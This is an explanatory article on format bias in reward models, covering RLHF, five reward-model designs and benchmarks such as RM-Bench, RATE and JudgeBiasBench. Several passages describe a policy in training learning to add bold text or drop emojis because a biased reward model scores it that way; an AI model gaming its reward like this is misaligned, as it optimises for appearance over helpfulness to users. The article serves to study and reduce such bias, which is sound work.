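# Format bias in reward models: how different designs favour styled responses, and how the bias is measured and reduced

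## What is a reward model, and what is format bias?

A reward model scores or ranks responses to a prompt, as a stand-in for human preference. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. A reward model has format bias if it systematically scores the same content differently depending on its presentation, such as the use of bold text, lists, headings, emojis, links or exclamation marks.

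Format bias matters because a language model in training learns to do whatever raises its score. If bold text raises the score, the model will use more of it, whether or not it makes the answer easier to read. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested seven preference models of five different designs, and each model's preferences were affected by at least one of the formats tested. The models differ in both their training data and how they produce a score, so it is not obvious how much of the bias comes from each difference.

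### From preference pairs to a score

Developers usually train models on human preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *One Bias After Another* (2026), a paper on biases in reward models, still calls a popular method. Most later work follows the account that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI gave in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They first trained the language model GPT-3 on example answers that contractors had written, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. The model then produced several responses to each prompt, and the contractors ranked them.

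Each ranking breaks up into preference pairs, which consist of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. The contractors saw between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of nine yields 36. Comparisons are popular because people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024, *RLHF Workflow*). Even so, the contractors of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. The labels can also come from an AI judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists AI preferences among the common kinds of data, but warns that they may carry over the judge's biases.

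The standard way to get from pairs to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952. Write x for the prompt and r(x, A) for the score of response A. The rule is:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function, σ, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If A scores 0.8 more than B, σ(0.8) is about 0.69, which means a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Because only the gap matters, scores of 100.8 and 100 give the same prediction as 0.8 and 0. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero.

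Training runs the rule backwards. The labels are known and the scores are not, so the training procedure looks for scores that make the labels probable. For each pair it computes a loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is 0.37 if the chosen response scores 0.8 higher than the rejected one, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 1.17 if the rejected response scores 0.8 higher. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss over many thousands of pairs. The formula includes which response the labeller preferred, but not why.

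### From a score to a trained policy

Researchers call the language model under training the policy. In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm (Ouyang and colleagues used one called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) changes the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. The quantity it tries to raise, on average over prompts and responses, is:

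r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability under a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference, and β sets its strength. If β = 0.1 and the policy makes a response twenty times more probable than the reference model does, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3. Training therefore favours a habit if it adds more to the reward than to the penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and preserves some variety in the responses.

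A reward model can also be useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n responses to a prompt and the reward model picks the one to keep. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that developers in production keep revising the preference data and the reward models. The pipeline therefore seldom runs just once, and a bias in the reward model has more than one chance to reach the policy.

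### The five designs

The formulas above do not specify where r(x, y) comes from. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes three types of source: discriminative models, which output a number directly; generative models, which judge by producing text; and implicit rewards. *RRC* (2026), a paper on rewards from generative models, describes the first two as the mainstream types. A division into five types is more useful for studying format bias.

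**Scalar reward models.** A language model processes text as tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks), and at each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, from which it normally predicts the next token. To build a scalar reward model, developers remove the final layer that makes this prediction and put a linear head in its place, a single set of weights that turns the hidden state into one number:

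r(x, y) = u · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the hidden state at the last token of the response and u is the set of weights. The model reads one prompt with one response and outputs one score, and developers usually train it with the Bradley-Terry loss. Ouyang and colleagues built their reward model this way, and *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) still describes this design as typical.

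**Multi-head reward models.** These also read one response at a time, but several heads each score a separate attribute, and a set of weights combines the results into one score. The best-known example is ArmoRM, from Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. It has 19 heads, for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and its score is:

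R(x, y) = g₁(x) r₁(x, y) + g₂(x) r₂(x, y) + … + g₁₉(x) r₁₉(x, y)

The r's are the attribute scores, corrected for verbosity. The g's are non-negative weights that add up to one, and a small second network computes them from the prompt alone. The network can therefore give more weight to safety when a prompt invites an unsafe answer, and more to helpfulness when the prompt is a mathematics problem. Part of the motivation was that preference pairs lose information. On a scale of 1 to 5, a pair graded 1 and 5 gets the same label as a pair graded 2 and 3. Wang, Xiong and colleagues fitted the heads directly to the grades, and used preference pairs only to train the second network.

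**Pairwise preference models.** Here the model reads the prompt and both responses together and outputs the probability that the first is better. In the version of Dong and colleagues, the input marks one response as A and the other as B, and the model's next token is its answer. With p(A) and p(B) for the probabilities of those two tokens:

P(first response preferred) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

Neither response gets a score of its own, so this design can represent preferences that run in a circle (A over B, B over C, C over A). The Bradley-Terry rule can't represent them because it assumes each response has a single score, and if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then C can't score higher than A.

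**Generative critics.** A generative critic reads one response or several and writes text: a critique, a verdict or a grade. Sometimes the written verdict is the whole output. To get a finer number, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, asked the model whether an answer was correct and took the probability of the token "Yes" as the score:

r(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, question)

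The model can answer immediately or write a critique first, in which case the probability also depends on the critique. Because two critiques of the same answer can differ, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues normally sampled 32 and averaged the results. The distinction between these models and pairwise models is not sharp. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) call their reward model in *GRAM* generative, although it reads two responses and predicts the token A or B, almost exactly as the model of Dong and colleagues does. The clearest difference is that a critic can write something before giving its verdict.

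**Implicit rewards.** Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains a policy on preference pairs without any separate reward model. It still defines a reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

This takes a prompt and one response, and measures how much more probable the trained model makes the response than the reference model does. It uses the same log-ratio as the penalty in the previous section because it is derived from the policy that best balances reward against that penalty. For any reward r, that policy's probabilities are those of the reference model multiplied by e^(r/β), then rescaled to add up to one. Solving for r gives the formula above plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry rule uses only the difference between the two responses' rewards, and both responses share the prompt, so the extra term cancels. DPO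 puts this reward into the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy on it directly.

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out that a scalar head and an implicit reward can share the same starting model, preference pairs and loss, and differ only in how the reward is computed from the network. Comparing the two therefore helps separate the effects of design from those of data.

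### What counts as format bias

A model that rates a well-formatted answer highly need not be biased, since the answer may also be good. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, make the distinction exact. Their paper introduces JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark of twelve judgment biases, and the word "judge" in it covers scalar reward models as well as critics. A judge J receives an instruction I, a set of responses R₁, R₂ and so on, and a context C, meaning the circumstances of the judgment. Let Q(I, Rᵢ) stand for the qualities of response Rᵢ that bear on the task. Ideally the judgment depends on nothing else:

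J = f( {Q(I, Rᵢ)} )

Real judgments may also depend on attributes Zᵢ of each response that are irrelevant to the task, such as tone, wordiness or formatting, and on the context:

J = f( {Q(I, Rᵢ)}, {Zᵢ}, C )

A judge has a bias when changes in Z or C systematically change the outcome while every Q stays the same. In format bias, the formatting is what changes. The effect must be systematic because one odd verdict could be chance, while a preference that recurs over hundreds of prompts is unlikely to be. The definition also assumes that the formatting is irrelevant to the task, which it would not be if the user had asked for a bulleted list.

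The definition covers bias against a format as well as bias towards one. Zhou, Huang and colleagues call their formatting category "beauty bias" and describe it as a tendency to prefer attractive formatting, but a judge that marks down bold text for reasons unrelated to the task also meets their formal condition. One scalar model tested by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues preferred the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs, where an indifferent model would come out near 50%. A policy trained with that reward model would learn to drop emojis even where they suit the request.

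Several other biases are easy to confuse with format bias. Length bias is the same kind of effect for the length of a response. The two often occur together, since a heading or an introductory line adds words, but a model can have either without the other. Position bias favours whichever response comes first (or last). It belongs to the context C rather than to the look of either response, and it can't arise in a model that scores responses one at a time. Sycophancy bias favours responses that agree with the user or flatter them, so it concerns what a response says and has little to do with how it looks. JudgeBiasBench uses "presentation bias" to mean position bias.

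Plain judgment error is different again, because the judge misjudges Q itself through a lack of knowledge or reasoning. Zhou, Huang and colleagues give the example of a judge that prefers "7" as the square root of 36 because it fails to detect that 7 times 7 is not 36. They object that earlier benchmarks labelled such failures as biases, which confuses a lack of ability with a preference. In principle, the two are easy to tell apart by removing the formatting and judging again, since an arithmetic error will remain but a mistake caused by the formatting should disappear.

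### One answer in two formats

Suppose the prompt asks for five countries that start with S, which is one of Zhang, Xiong and colleagues' examples. The plain answer is "Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Singapore, Senegal". The formatted answer lists the same names in the same order, each in bold on its own bulleted line. The formatting adds only a few tokens to the model's input, because Markdown, the notation that chatbots commonly use, marks bold text with a pair of asterisks on either side. Two responses that differ in only one feature are a minimal pair. This example changes two features, bold and bullets, to keep it short.

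The figures below are invented. They show what each design would compute if it had a mild bias towards the formatted version.

| Design | Plain answer | Formatted answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | score 1.9 | score 2.7 | gap of 0.8, a 69% preference for the formatted answer |
| Multi-head reward model | combined score 0.74 | combined score 0.76 | gap of 0.02 |
| Pairwise preference model | no separate score | no separate score | 70% for the formatted answer when it comes first, 60% when it comes second |
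| Generative critic | "Yes" with probability 0.90 | "Yes" with probability 0.94 | gap of 0.04 |
| Implicit reward (β = 0.1) | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 | gap of 0.4, a 60% preference for the formatted answer |

The multi-head model's weights come from the prompt, so they are the same for both answers and the gap must come from the attribute heads. Suppose the heads are helpfulness, correctness and coherence, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the formatted answer gains 0.02 on helpfulness, nothing on correctness and 0.05 on coherence, its combined score rises by 0.01 + 0 + 0.01 = 0.02. The pairwise model's 70% and 60% differ because of position, so their average, 65%, is the better estimate of the effect of formatting. The implicit reward depends on log-probabilities. In this example, training has raised the plain answer's log-probability by 1 and the formatted answer's by 5.

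Raw scores from different reward model designs are on different scales, so a fair comparison uses which of the two answers wins and how often. The gap of 0.02 in the table therefore isn't necessarily the smallest bias. When Wang, Xiong and colleagues trained the weights of ArmoRM, they multiplied score gaps by an adjustable factor, which started at 100, before applying the Bradley-Terry rule. At that starting value, a gap of 0.02 becomes 2, which corresponds to an 88% preference.

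## How is format bias measured?

If formatted responses score higher than unformatted ones in a large set of ordinary responses, this is only weak evidence of format bias, because formatting is correlated with other properties that can affect the score.

Suppose half the responses come from a strong language model and half from a weak one. The strong model uses lists in 80% of its answers and is right 90% of the time, with or without a list. The weak model uses lists in 20% of its answers and is right 50% of the time, again with or without a list. A reward model that gives 1 to every correct answer and 0 to every wrong one, regardless of formatting, would give an average score of 0.82 to answers with lists and 0.58 to answers without. Lists would correlate with higher scores even though the reward model has no format bias. If the weak model used lists more often than the strong one, the difference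 in their accuracy could instead hide a real bias towards lists.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore rejects simple correlation and compares responses that differ mainly in one feature. Researchers can make such comparisons in several ways, but each misses something.

### Minimal pairs and win rates

The most direct way is to take a formatted response and remove the formatting. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took prompts from real chatbot conversations and had seven open language models answer them. They kept responses that contained a given pattern, such as bold text, and made a second copy without it. This gave them 200 pairs for each of six patterns: bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". The measure is the win rate of the version with the pattern:

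win rate = (wins + ½ × ties) / number of pairs

An unbiased model will rarely have a win rate of exactly 50%. With 200 pairs and no ties, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. An unbiased model will land within two standard errors of 50% about 95% of the time, so any win rate from roughly 43% to 57% is compatible with no bias. That range includes ArmoRM's 55% for emojis but not the 64.5% for links from FsfairX, a scalar reward model. Seven judges and six patterns give 42 win rates, and about two of them would fall outside the range by chance even if no judge were biased.

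Counting a tie as half a win keeps an indifferent model at 50%, but models with similar win rates can then differ in how often they prefer the plain version. The pairwise model in the test had a win rate of 70.5% for emojis. It preferred the emoji version in 48.5% of pairs, tied in 44% and preferred the plain version in 7.5%. FsfairX had a similar win rate of 68.5% for lists, but it had no ties and preferred the plain version in 31.5% of pairs. Ties also reduce the sampling error, because each one counts as exactly 50%. With 44% ties, the standard error falls to about 2.6 points.

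At least one published win rate is unreliable. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues give Zephyr, a model trained with DPO, a win rate of 50% on lists in their main results but 82% in their detailed breakdown.

A win rate measures how often a model prefers a format but not how strongly, which is its main weakness. A reward model that adds 0.01 to the score of every response with bold text would have a 100% win rate on perfectly matched pairs, and so would one that adds 5. Only the second is likely to rank a bad answer in bold above a good plain one. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues give two examples in which formatting reversed a preference, which is too few to show how often this happens. In one, GPT-4 compared two answers to a question about the shadow of a 60-metre building. It preferred answer B to answer A, but preferred A once A had bold text.

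### Format against correctness: RM-Bench

One can measure format bias by setting formatting against correctness. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built RM-Bench, which does this for chat, code, mathematics and safety. Each prompt has a correct response and a wrong one. For chat, the researchers showed GPT-4o 23 examples of sentences with an error inserted and had it corrupt its own correct answers in the same way. In one wrong answer, Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum entanglement instead of superposition. Human annotators checked both versions. For code and mathematics, GPT-4o answered each prompt several times, and the researchers used unit tests or known solutions to pick one right and one wrong attempt. For safety, the wrong response either helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

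Every response then appears in three styles. The originals are detailed and use Markdown. GPT-4o removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, then summarised that to make a concise one. Three styles of correct response against three styles of wrong response give nine comparisons for each prompt:

| | Wrong: concise | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
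| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy are each the average of three cells. The chat domain has 183 prompts, so each average covers 549 comparisons. FsfairX's published averages in this domain are 93.3% on Easy, 72.1% on Normal and 18.6% on Hard. This means it chose the correct answer 512 times when that answer had the richer style, 396 times when the styles matched, and 102 times when the wrong answer had the richer style.

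Suppose a reward model adds, on average, *a* points for correctness and *b* points for the richer style. The correct response then leads by *a* + *b* in the Easy cells, *a* in the Normal cells and *a* − *b* in the Hard cells. Suppose also that other differences between the two responses add noise that is equally likely to favour either one. Accuracy can then fall below 50% only if the average lead is negative, which in the Hard cells means that style outweighs correctness (*b* > *a*). Failing to detect errors would, by itself, give an accuracy of about 50%. FsfairX also got 72% right when the styles matched, so it could detect many of these errors but still scored the wrong answer higher when that answer had the richer style.

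Easy accuracy minus Hard accuracy is positive if the model rewards richer style, near zero if style has no effect, and negative if the model penalises it. For FsfairX in chat, the difference is +74.7 points. SteerLM-70B scored 41.4% on Easy and 68.9% on Hard, a difference of −27.5 points, so it tended to favour plainer responses.

Hard accuracy alone is harder to interpret. Across all four domains, Eurus-RM-7B and one of the Tulu reward models both scored about 40% on Hard. Eurus scored 87.2% on Easy and 70.2% on Normal, so it often picked the correct response, but less often when style favoured the wrong one. The Tulu model scored 55.2% and 48.1%, so it was close to chance on all three. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy also depends on ability. If a is large enough, a model will get nearly everything right on both, even if b is well above zero.

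#### Scores then and now

In 2024, the best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored only 46.6% on Hard, worse than guessing. Another model at the time scored 69.6% on Hard but only 53.6% on Easy, so it leaned towards plainer responses.

Recent Hard scores on RM-Bench show that style still commonly misleads reward models, but not all of them. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 44.6% and 60.0% for five scalar reward models before any correction. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports 42.4% for a reward model trained from Gemma 2 9B on a standard preference dataset, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points over five training runs. The best models do far better. Wizwand's *reward modeling* leaderboard lists Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M at 96% overall. Because the overall score is the average of Easy, Normal and Hard,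 this model must score at least about 88% on Hard.

Hard scores from different papers may not be directly comparable. The same model, InternLM2-7B, scored 45.1% in the 2024 results and 58.3% in the 2026 results of Liu, Miao and colleagues. Most of the difference comes from the averaging. The original method weights the four domains equally, while the 2026 figure pools all the pairs, giving more weight to mathematics and safety, where this model does well. Equal weights would lower the 58.3% to 46.9%, and the highest of the five scores from 60.0% to 54.9%.

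#### What RM-Bench leaves out

Liu, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that RM-Bench covers only length and Markdown. They noticed, for example, that one reward model strongly preferred code without explanation, a preference the benchmark doesn't test. RM-Bench also tests headings, bold text and lists together, so a low Hard score doesn't show which of them is responsible.

Length and Markdown are not cleanly separated either. The correct chat responses average 351 tokens in the detailed plain style and 423 with Markdown. In the safety domain the averages are 172 and 385, a gap too large for Markdown symbols alone to explain, so the versions must also differ in content. In the published example about Schrödinger's cat, the correct Markdown version describes the Geiger counter, the poison and the hammer, which the plain version omits. A reward model that prefers the Markdown version of that answer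 may be responding to the extra information.

### Rewriting twice: RATE

The problem with the cat example arises because a language model does the rewriting. A model told to change only the format may also drop details, add an introduction, fix a typo or replace a word. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a sentence about the benefits of exercise is turned into a numbered list, and "improved mood" becomes "mood elevation". In one of the GPT-4 reversals that Zhang, Xiong and colleagues present, the formatted answer lacks a sentence that the plain one has. A reward model may then prefer one version because of these other changes rather than its format.

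Bharadwaj and colleagues deal with part of this problem through a protocol called RATE, short for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators. It has three steps:

1. A language model rewrites the original response to add the feature, for example by turning prose into a list.
2. The language model rewrites the result again to take the feature out.
3. The reward model compares the two rewritten versions, and the original plays no part.

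If the rewriter always tidies the grammar or makes the tone more formal, the list and the prose rewritten from it will both show the change, and its effect cancels. Comparing the list with the original would have counted the tidier grammar as part of the list's effect. If turning prose into a list removes the reasoning that links the points, the comparison is still fair as long as the second rewrite doesn't restore that reasoning, because both versions lack it. But RATE can't cancel changes that only the second rewrite makes. If that rewrite invents new links, the prose version gains content that the list doesn't have.

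Two measures follow from these comparisons. Write sᵢ(with) and sᵢ(without) for the reward model's scores for pair i. The skew rate is the share of pairs in which the model prefers the version with the feature:

skew = (1/N) × number of pairs with sᵢ(with) > sᵢ(without)

This is a win rate, except that a tie counts as zero and not as a half. The second measure brings in people. For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs and took the majority. With mᵢ = 1 if the model prefers the version with the feature and 0 if not, and hᵢ the same for the human majority:

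miscalibration = (1/N) × Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

This measure is the share of pairs on which the model disagrees with the human majority. The ideal skew is therefore the human skew, rather than the 50% that is neutral for a win rate, because people may have good reasons to prefer lists for some questions.

A model's skew does not determine its miscalibration. Models in this study preferred the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of the structure pairs, the lowest figure for any of the five features tested, because people usually preferred the structured version too. A model can also match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. Suppose that people and the model each prefer the list in 60 pairs out of 100, but that only 40 of those pairs are the same. The skew rates are identical, but the miscalibration is 40%, because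 there are 20 pairs where only the model prefers the list and 20 where only people do.

Zero miscalibration is not a realistic target. When two versions are about equally good, the majority of three votes depends partly on chance, so even an excellent model will disagree with some of those majorities. The sample is also small. With 100 pairs, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. Finally, because human preferences are the standard, the measure can't detect a bias that people and the model share.

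### JudgeBiasBench and the bias sensitivity rate

Zhou and colleagues also rely on rewriting, but they start with pairs in which one response is better and test whether formatting can overturn a correct judgment. For each bias in JudgeBiasBench, they drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of human preferences. They excluded pairs in which the rejected response was more than twice as long as the chosen one, except in the test for length bias. To test formatting bias, they instructed the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to remove attractive formatting from the chosen response and add it to the rejected one, changing as little else as possible.

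Rewriting can also change which response is better, so Zhou and colleagues used a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge each new pair. They kept a pair only if the model's verdict matched the original human preference. For formatting, they kept 304 of the 500 pairs.

The measure compares a judge's verdicts before and after the change:

bias sensitivity rate = (verdicts right before and wrong after) / (verdicts right before)

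Only pairs that the judge got right before the change count, which keeps many plain errors of judgment out of the result. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, for example, was right on 250 of the 304 original pairs (82.2%). After the change, it was wrong on 51 of those 250 (20.4%). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 16% to 26%, using the Wilson method that Zhou and colleagues use for their pooled results. The model is a close relative of the one that scored 96% on RM-Bench, so a very good result on one benchmark may not carry over to another.

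Some of those 51 reversals may have little to do with formatting. If two responses are nearly equal in quality, any rewriting can change the verdict, so even an unbiased judge would have a rate above zero. Reversals in the other direction, from wrong to right, give a sense of how common this is. Over all the biases tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,087 reversals from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, which is a clear bias towards the injected features. The same Skywork model had 288 and 243, a difference that just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). The published counts combine all the biases, so they can't be used to work out how much of the 20.4% for formatting is noise.

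The rate also detects only a bias towards formatting. The test always adds formatting to the worse response, so a judge that dislikes formatting will find these pairs easier after the change and look robust. RM-Bench would reveal this bias because the judge would score lower on Easy than on Hard.

The filter may also distort the benchmark, because Gemini 2.5 Pro may have some format bias too. If formatting led it to choose the response that humans had not preferred, the filter removed the pair. The 196 discarded pairs may therefore include some of the most misleading ones, in which case the benchmark understates format bias. Other pairs will have been removed correctly, because the rewriting changed which response was better.

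### Arena-StyleConflict: no rewriting at all

Liu, Miao and colleagues use existing responses instead of rewriting them. They started from Arena Human Preference 140K, a collection of votes by people who had compared the answers of two chatbots. They kept English conversations with a single exchange, no code and a clear winner. From these they selected pairs in which the person voted for the shorter response, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The resulting test set, Arena-StyleConflict, has 1,000 pairs. A reward model's score is its accuracy, the share of pairs on which it agrees with the vote.

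Five scalar reward models scored between 20.3% and 50.7%, averaging 32.8%. The standard error for one model is about 1.5 points, so sampling error can't explain the scores far below 50%. Nobody edited the responses, so a rewriter's habits can't explain those scores either.

The two responses come from different chatbots and may differ in accuracy, tone and anything else, so a low score can't be attributed to formatting alone. The rule also requires at least as much Markdown, not more, so some pairs may have equal amounts or none. All pairs differ in length by 30% or more, so the test is at least as much about length as about formatting.

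Selecting votes by their outcome causes another problem. Some people vote carelessly or have unusual tastes, and if most people prefer the longer response, a set of only votes against it over-represents these voters. A good reward model should then fall slightly short of perfect agreement with the set. Yet a rule that always picks the shorter response, without reading either, would score 100%, because the person chose the shorter response in every pair.

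## Do some designs favour formatting more than others?

Two studies have compared several designs on the same test of format bias, and their results disagree. In the first, models that compare two responses side by side favoured formatting more consistently than models that score one response at a time. In the second, the two groups were about equally biased on average, but models within each group differed by 30 to 50 percentage points. Design can't explain the differences within each group, so something else about the models must matter a great deal.

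### Seven models and six patterns

In the first study, published at the ACL conference in 2025, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave seven models the same 200 minimal pairs for each of six patterns. GPT-4 Turbo is a general chatbot that they prompted to act as a judge, while the Skywork critic is a smaller model trained for judging. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to reduce several biases, though not format bias specifically.

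The table gives the win rate (%) of the version with the pattern. The last column, which is not in the paper, is the average distance of the six win rates from 50%, in either direction.

| Model | Design | Bold | Lists | Emojis | Exclamation marks | Links | Affirmative opening | Mean distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | generative critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 | 37 |
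| GPT-4 Turbo | generative critic (prompted) | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 | 35 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | pairwise | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 | 27 |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B | scalar | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 | 24 |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B | scalar | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 | 21 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | multi-head | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 | 19 |
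| Zephyr-Beta-Mistral-7B | implicit reward (DPO) | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 | 16 |

Bold text had the most consistent effect. Six of the seven models preferred it, five of them with win rates of about 90% or higher. Win rates varied most for emojis, from 15% to 97.25%.

Because of sampling error, even an unbiased model would have a mean distance of about 3. Each average has a sampling error of at most about 1.5 points, so the gap between the critic and Zephyr is real, but the gaps of two or three points lower in the table could be due to chance. The order stays the same if affirmative openings, which are more about wording than formatting, are left out. The order would change if Zephyr's win rate for lists is really 82%, as in the detailed breakdown, rather than 50%. Zephyr's mean distance would then be 21, and ArmoRM's would be the lowest.

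Zhang, Xiong and colleagues count a model as biased only if it prefers a pattern, not if it avoids one. They describe FsfairX as biased on every pattern except emojis and exclamation marks, yet it chose the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs, which is further from 50% than its result for lists. They describe Zephyr as biased only towards exclamation marks and links, although it rejected the version with an affirmative opening in 79% of pairs. They also list the pairwise model as biased on all six patterns, although its win rate for affirmative openings was 47.75%, with ties in 70.5% of pairs.

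The models divide more clearly when bias against a pattern is counted as well as bias towards it. Of the 42 win rates, 27 are above the 43% to 57% range that sampling error could produce in an unbiased model, 11 are below it, and 4 are within it. All 11 low win rates come from FsfairX, OffsetBias, ArmoRM and Zephyr, the four models that score one response at a time. Averaged over the six patterns, these models' win rates are between 44% and 55%, compared with 76% to 87% for the three models that take both responses together. The four models' averages are close to 50% because their high and low win rates cancel out, even though formatting does affect their scores.

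This looks like an effect of design, but the sample is very small. Only the scalar design has two dedicated reward models in the test, and one is a retrained copy of the other.

### Eighteen judges on JudgeBiasBench

Zhou and colleagues tested more models of each kind, running 11 generative judges and 7 scalar reward models on JudgeBiasBench, which moves a bias feature from the better response to the worse one. Seven of the generative judges are prompted general language models, and other developers had fine-tuned the remaining four for judging. The figures are bias sensitivity rates (%), so lower is better.

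| Judge | Kind | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | generative, prompted | 12.2 | 13.0 |
| o4-mini | generative, prompted | 13.7 | 30.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | generative, prompted | 17.6 | 22.5 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | generative, prompted | 22.1 | 11.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | generative, prompted | 22.4 | 41.2 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | generative, prompted | 41.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | generative, prompted | 42.2 | 36.2 |
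| JudgeLM-7B | generative, fine-tuned | 35.9 | 59.1 |
| Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B | generative, fine-tuned | 47.9 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | generative, fine-tuned | 53.2 | 51.2 |
| Auto-J-13B | generative, fine-tuned | 61.9 | 73.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | scalar | 20.4 | 15.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | scalar | 22.2 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | scalar | 35.2 | 38.2 |
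| Llama-3.1-8B-Base-RM-RB2 | scalar | 38.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2 | scalar | 40.4 | 30.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | scalar | 46.8 | 22.2 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-rewardmodel-ft | scalar | 50.2 | 21.4 |

On formatting, the generative judges average 34% and the scalar models 36%. Scores vary far more within each kind, from 12% to 62% for generative judges and from 20% to 50% for scalar models. Sampling error explains little of this variation, since the standard error for a single judge is only two to four points. Among the generative judges, the four fine-tuned critics average 50% and the seven prompted models 24%, a much larger gap than the one between generative judges and scalar models.

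The gap is larger for length, where the generative judges average 39% and the scalar models 25%, but leaving out the two worst generative judges, Auto-J-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, roughly halves the gap. A model that is less prone to one bias isn't always less prone to the other. GRM-Llama3-8B has one of the lower rates for length but one of the highest for formatting, while Qwen3-8B is the other way round.

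Some of the high rates may reflect poor judgment more than bias. A judge that guessed at random would have a bias sensitivity rate of 50%, because half of its correct answers would become wrong on the second try. JudgeLM-7B judged only 54.9% of the original formatting pairs correctly, so its rate of 35.9% is hard to interpret. Auto-J-13B and Prometheus-7B judged about 67% of the pairs correctly, and the scalar models judged 78% to 82% correctly.

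The generative judges in this test also compare two responses, yet they were no more biased on average than the scalar models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the first study, because a weak preference can produce a high win rate. A judge that uses formatting only to break ties could have a win rate of 100% on minimal pairs and a bias sensitivity rate near zero. JudgeBiasBench also doesn't detect bias against formatting, which the first study found only in models that score one response at a time.

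### Differences other than design

Both studies compared existing models from different developers, who had chosen different training data, base models and sizes. Any of these choices could have produced the differences in the tables.

The most obvious difference between the scalar models and the prompted judges on JudgeBiasBench is size. The scalar models all have about 8 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Instruct are many times larger. Zhou and colleagues suggest that general-purpose judges resist bias because they have greater capacity and knowledge. Only two prompted judges are known to be close to the scalar models in size. Their rates for formatting, 22.4% for Qwen3-8B and 42.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, are within the scalar models' range.

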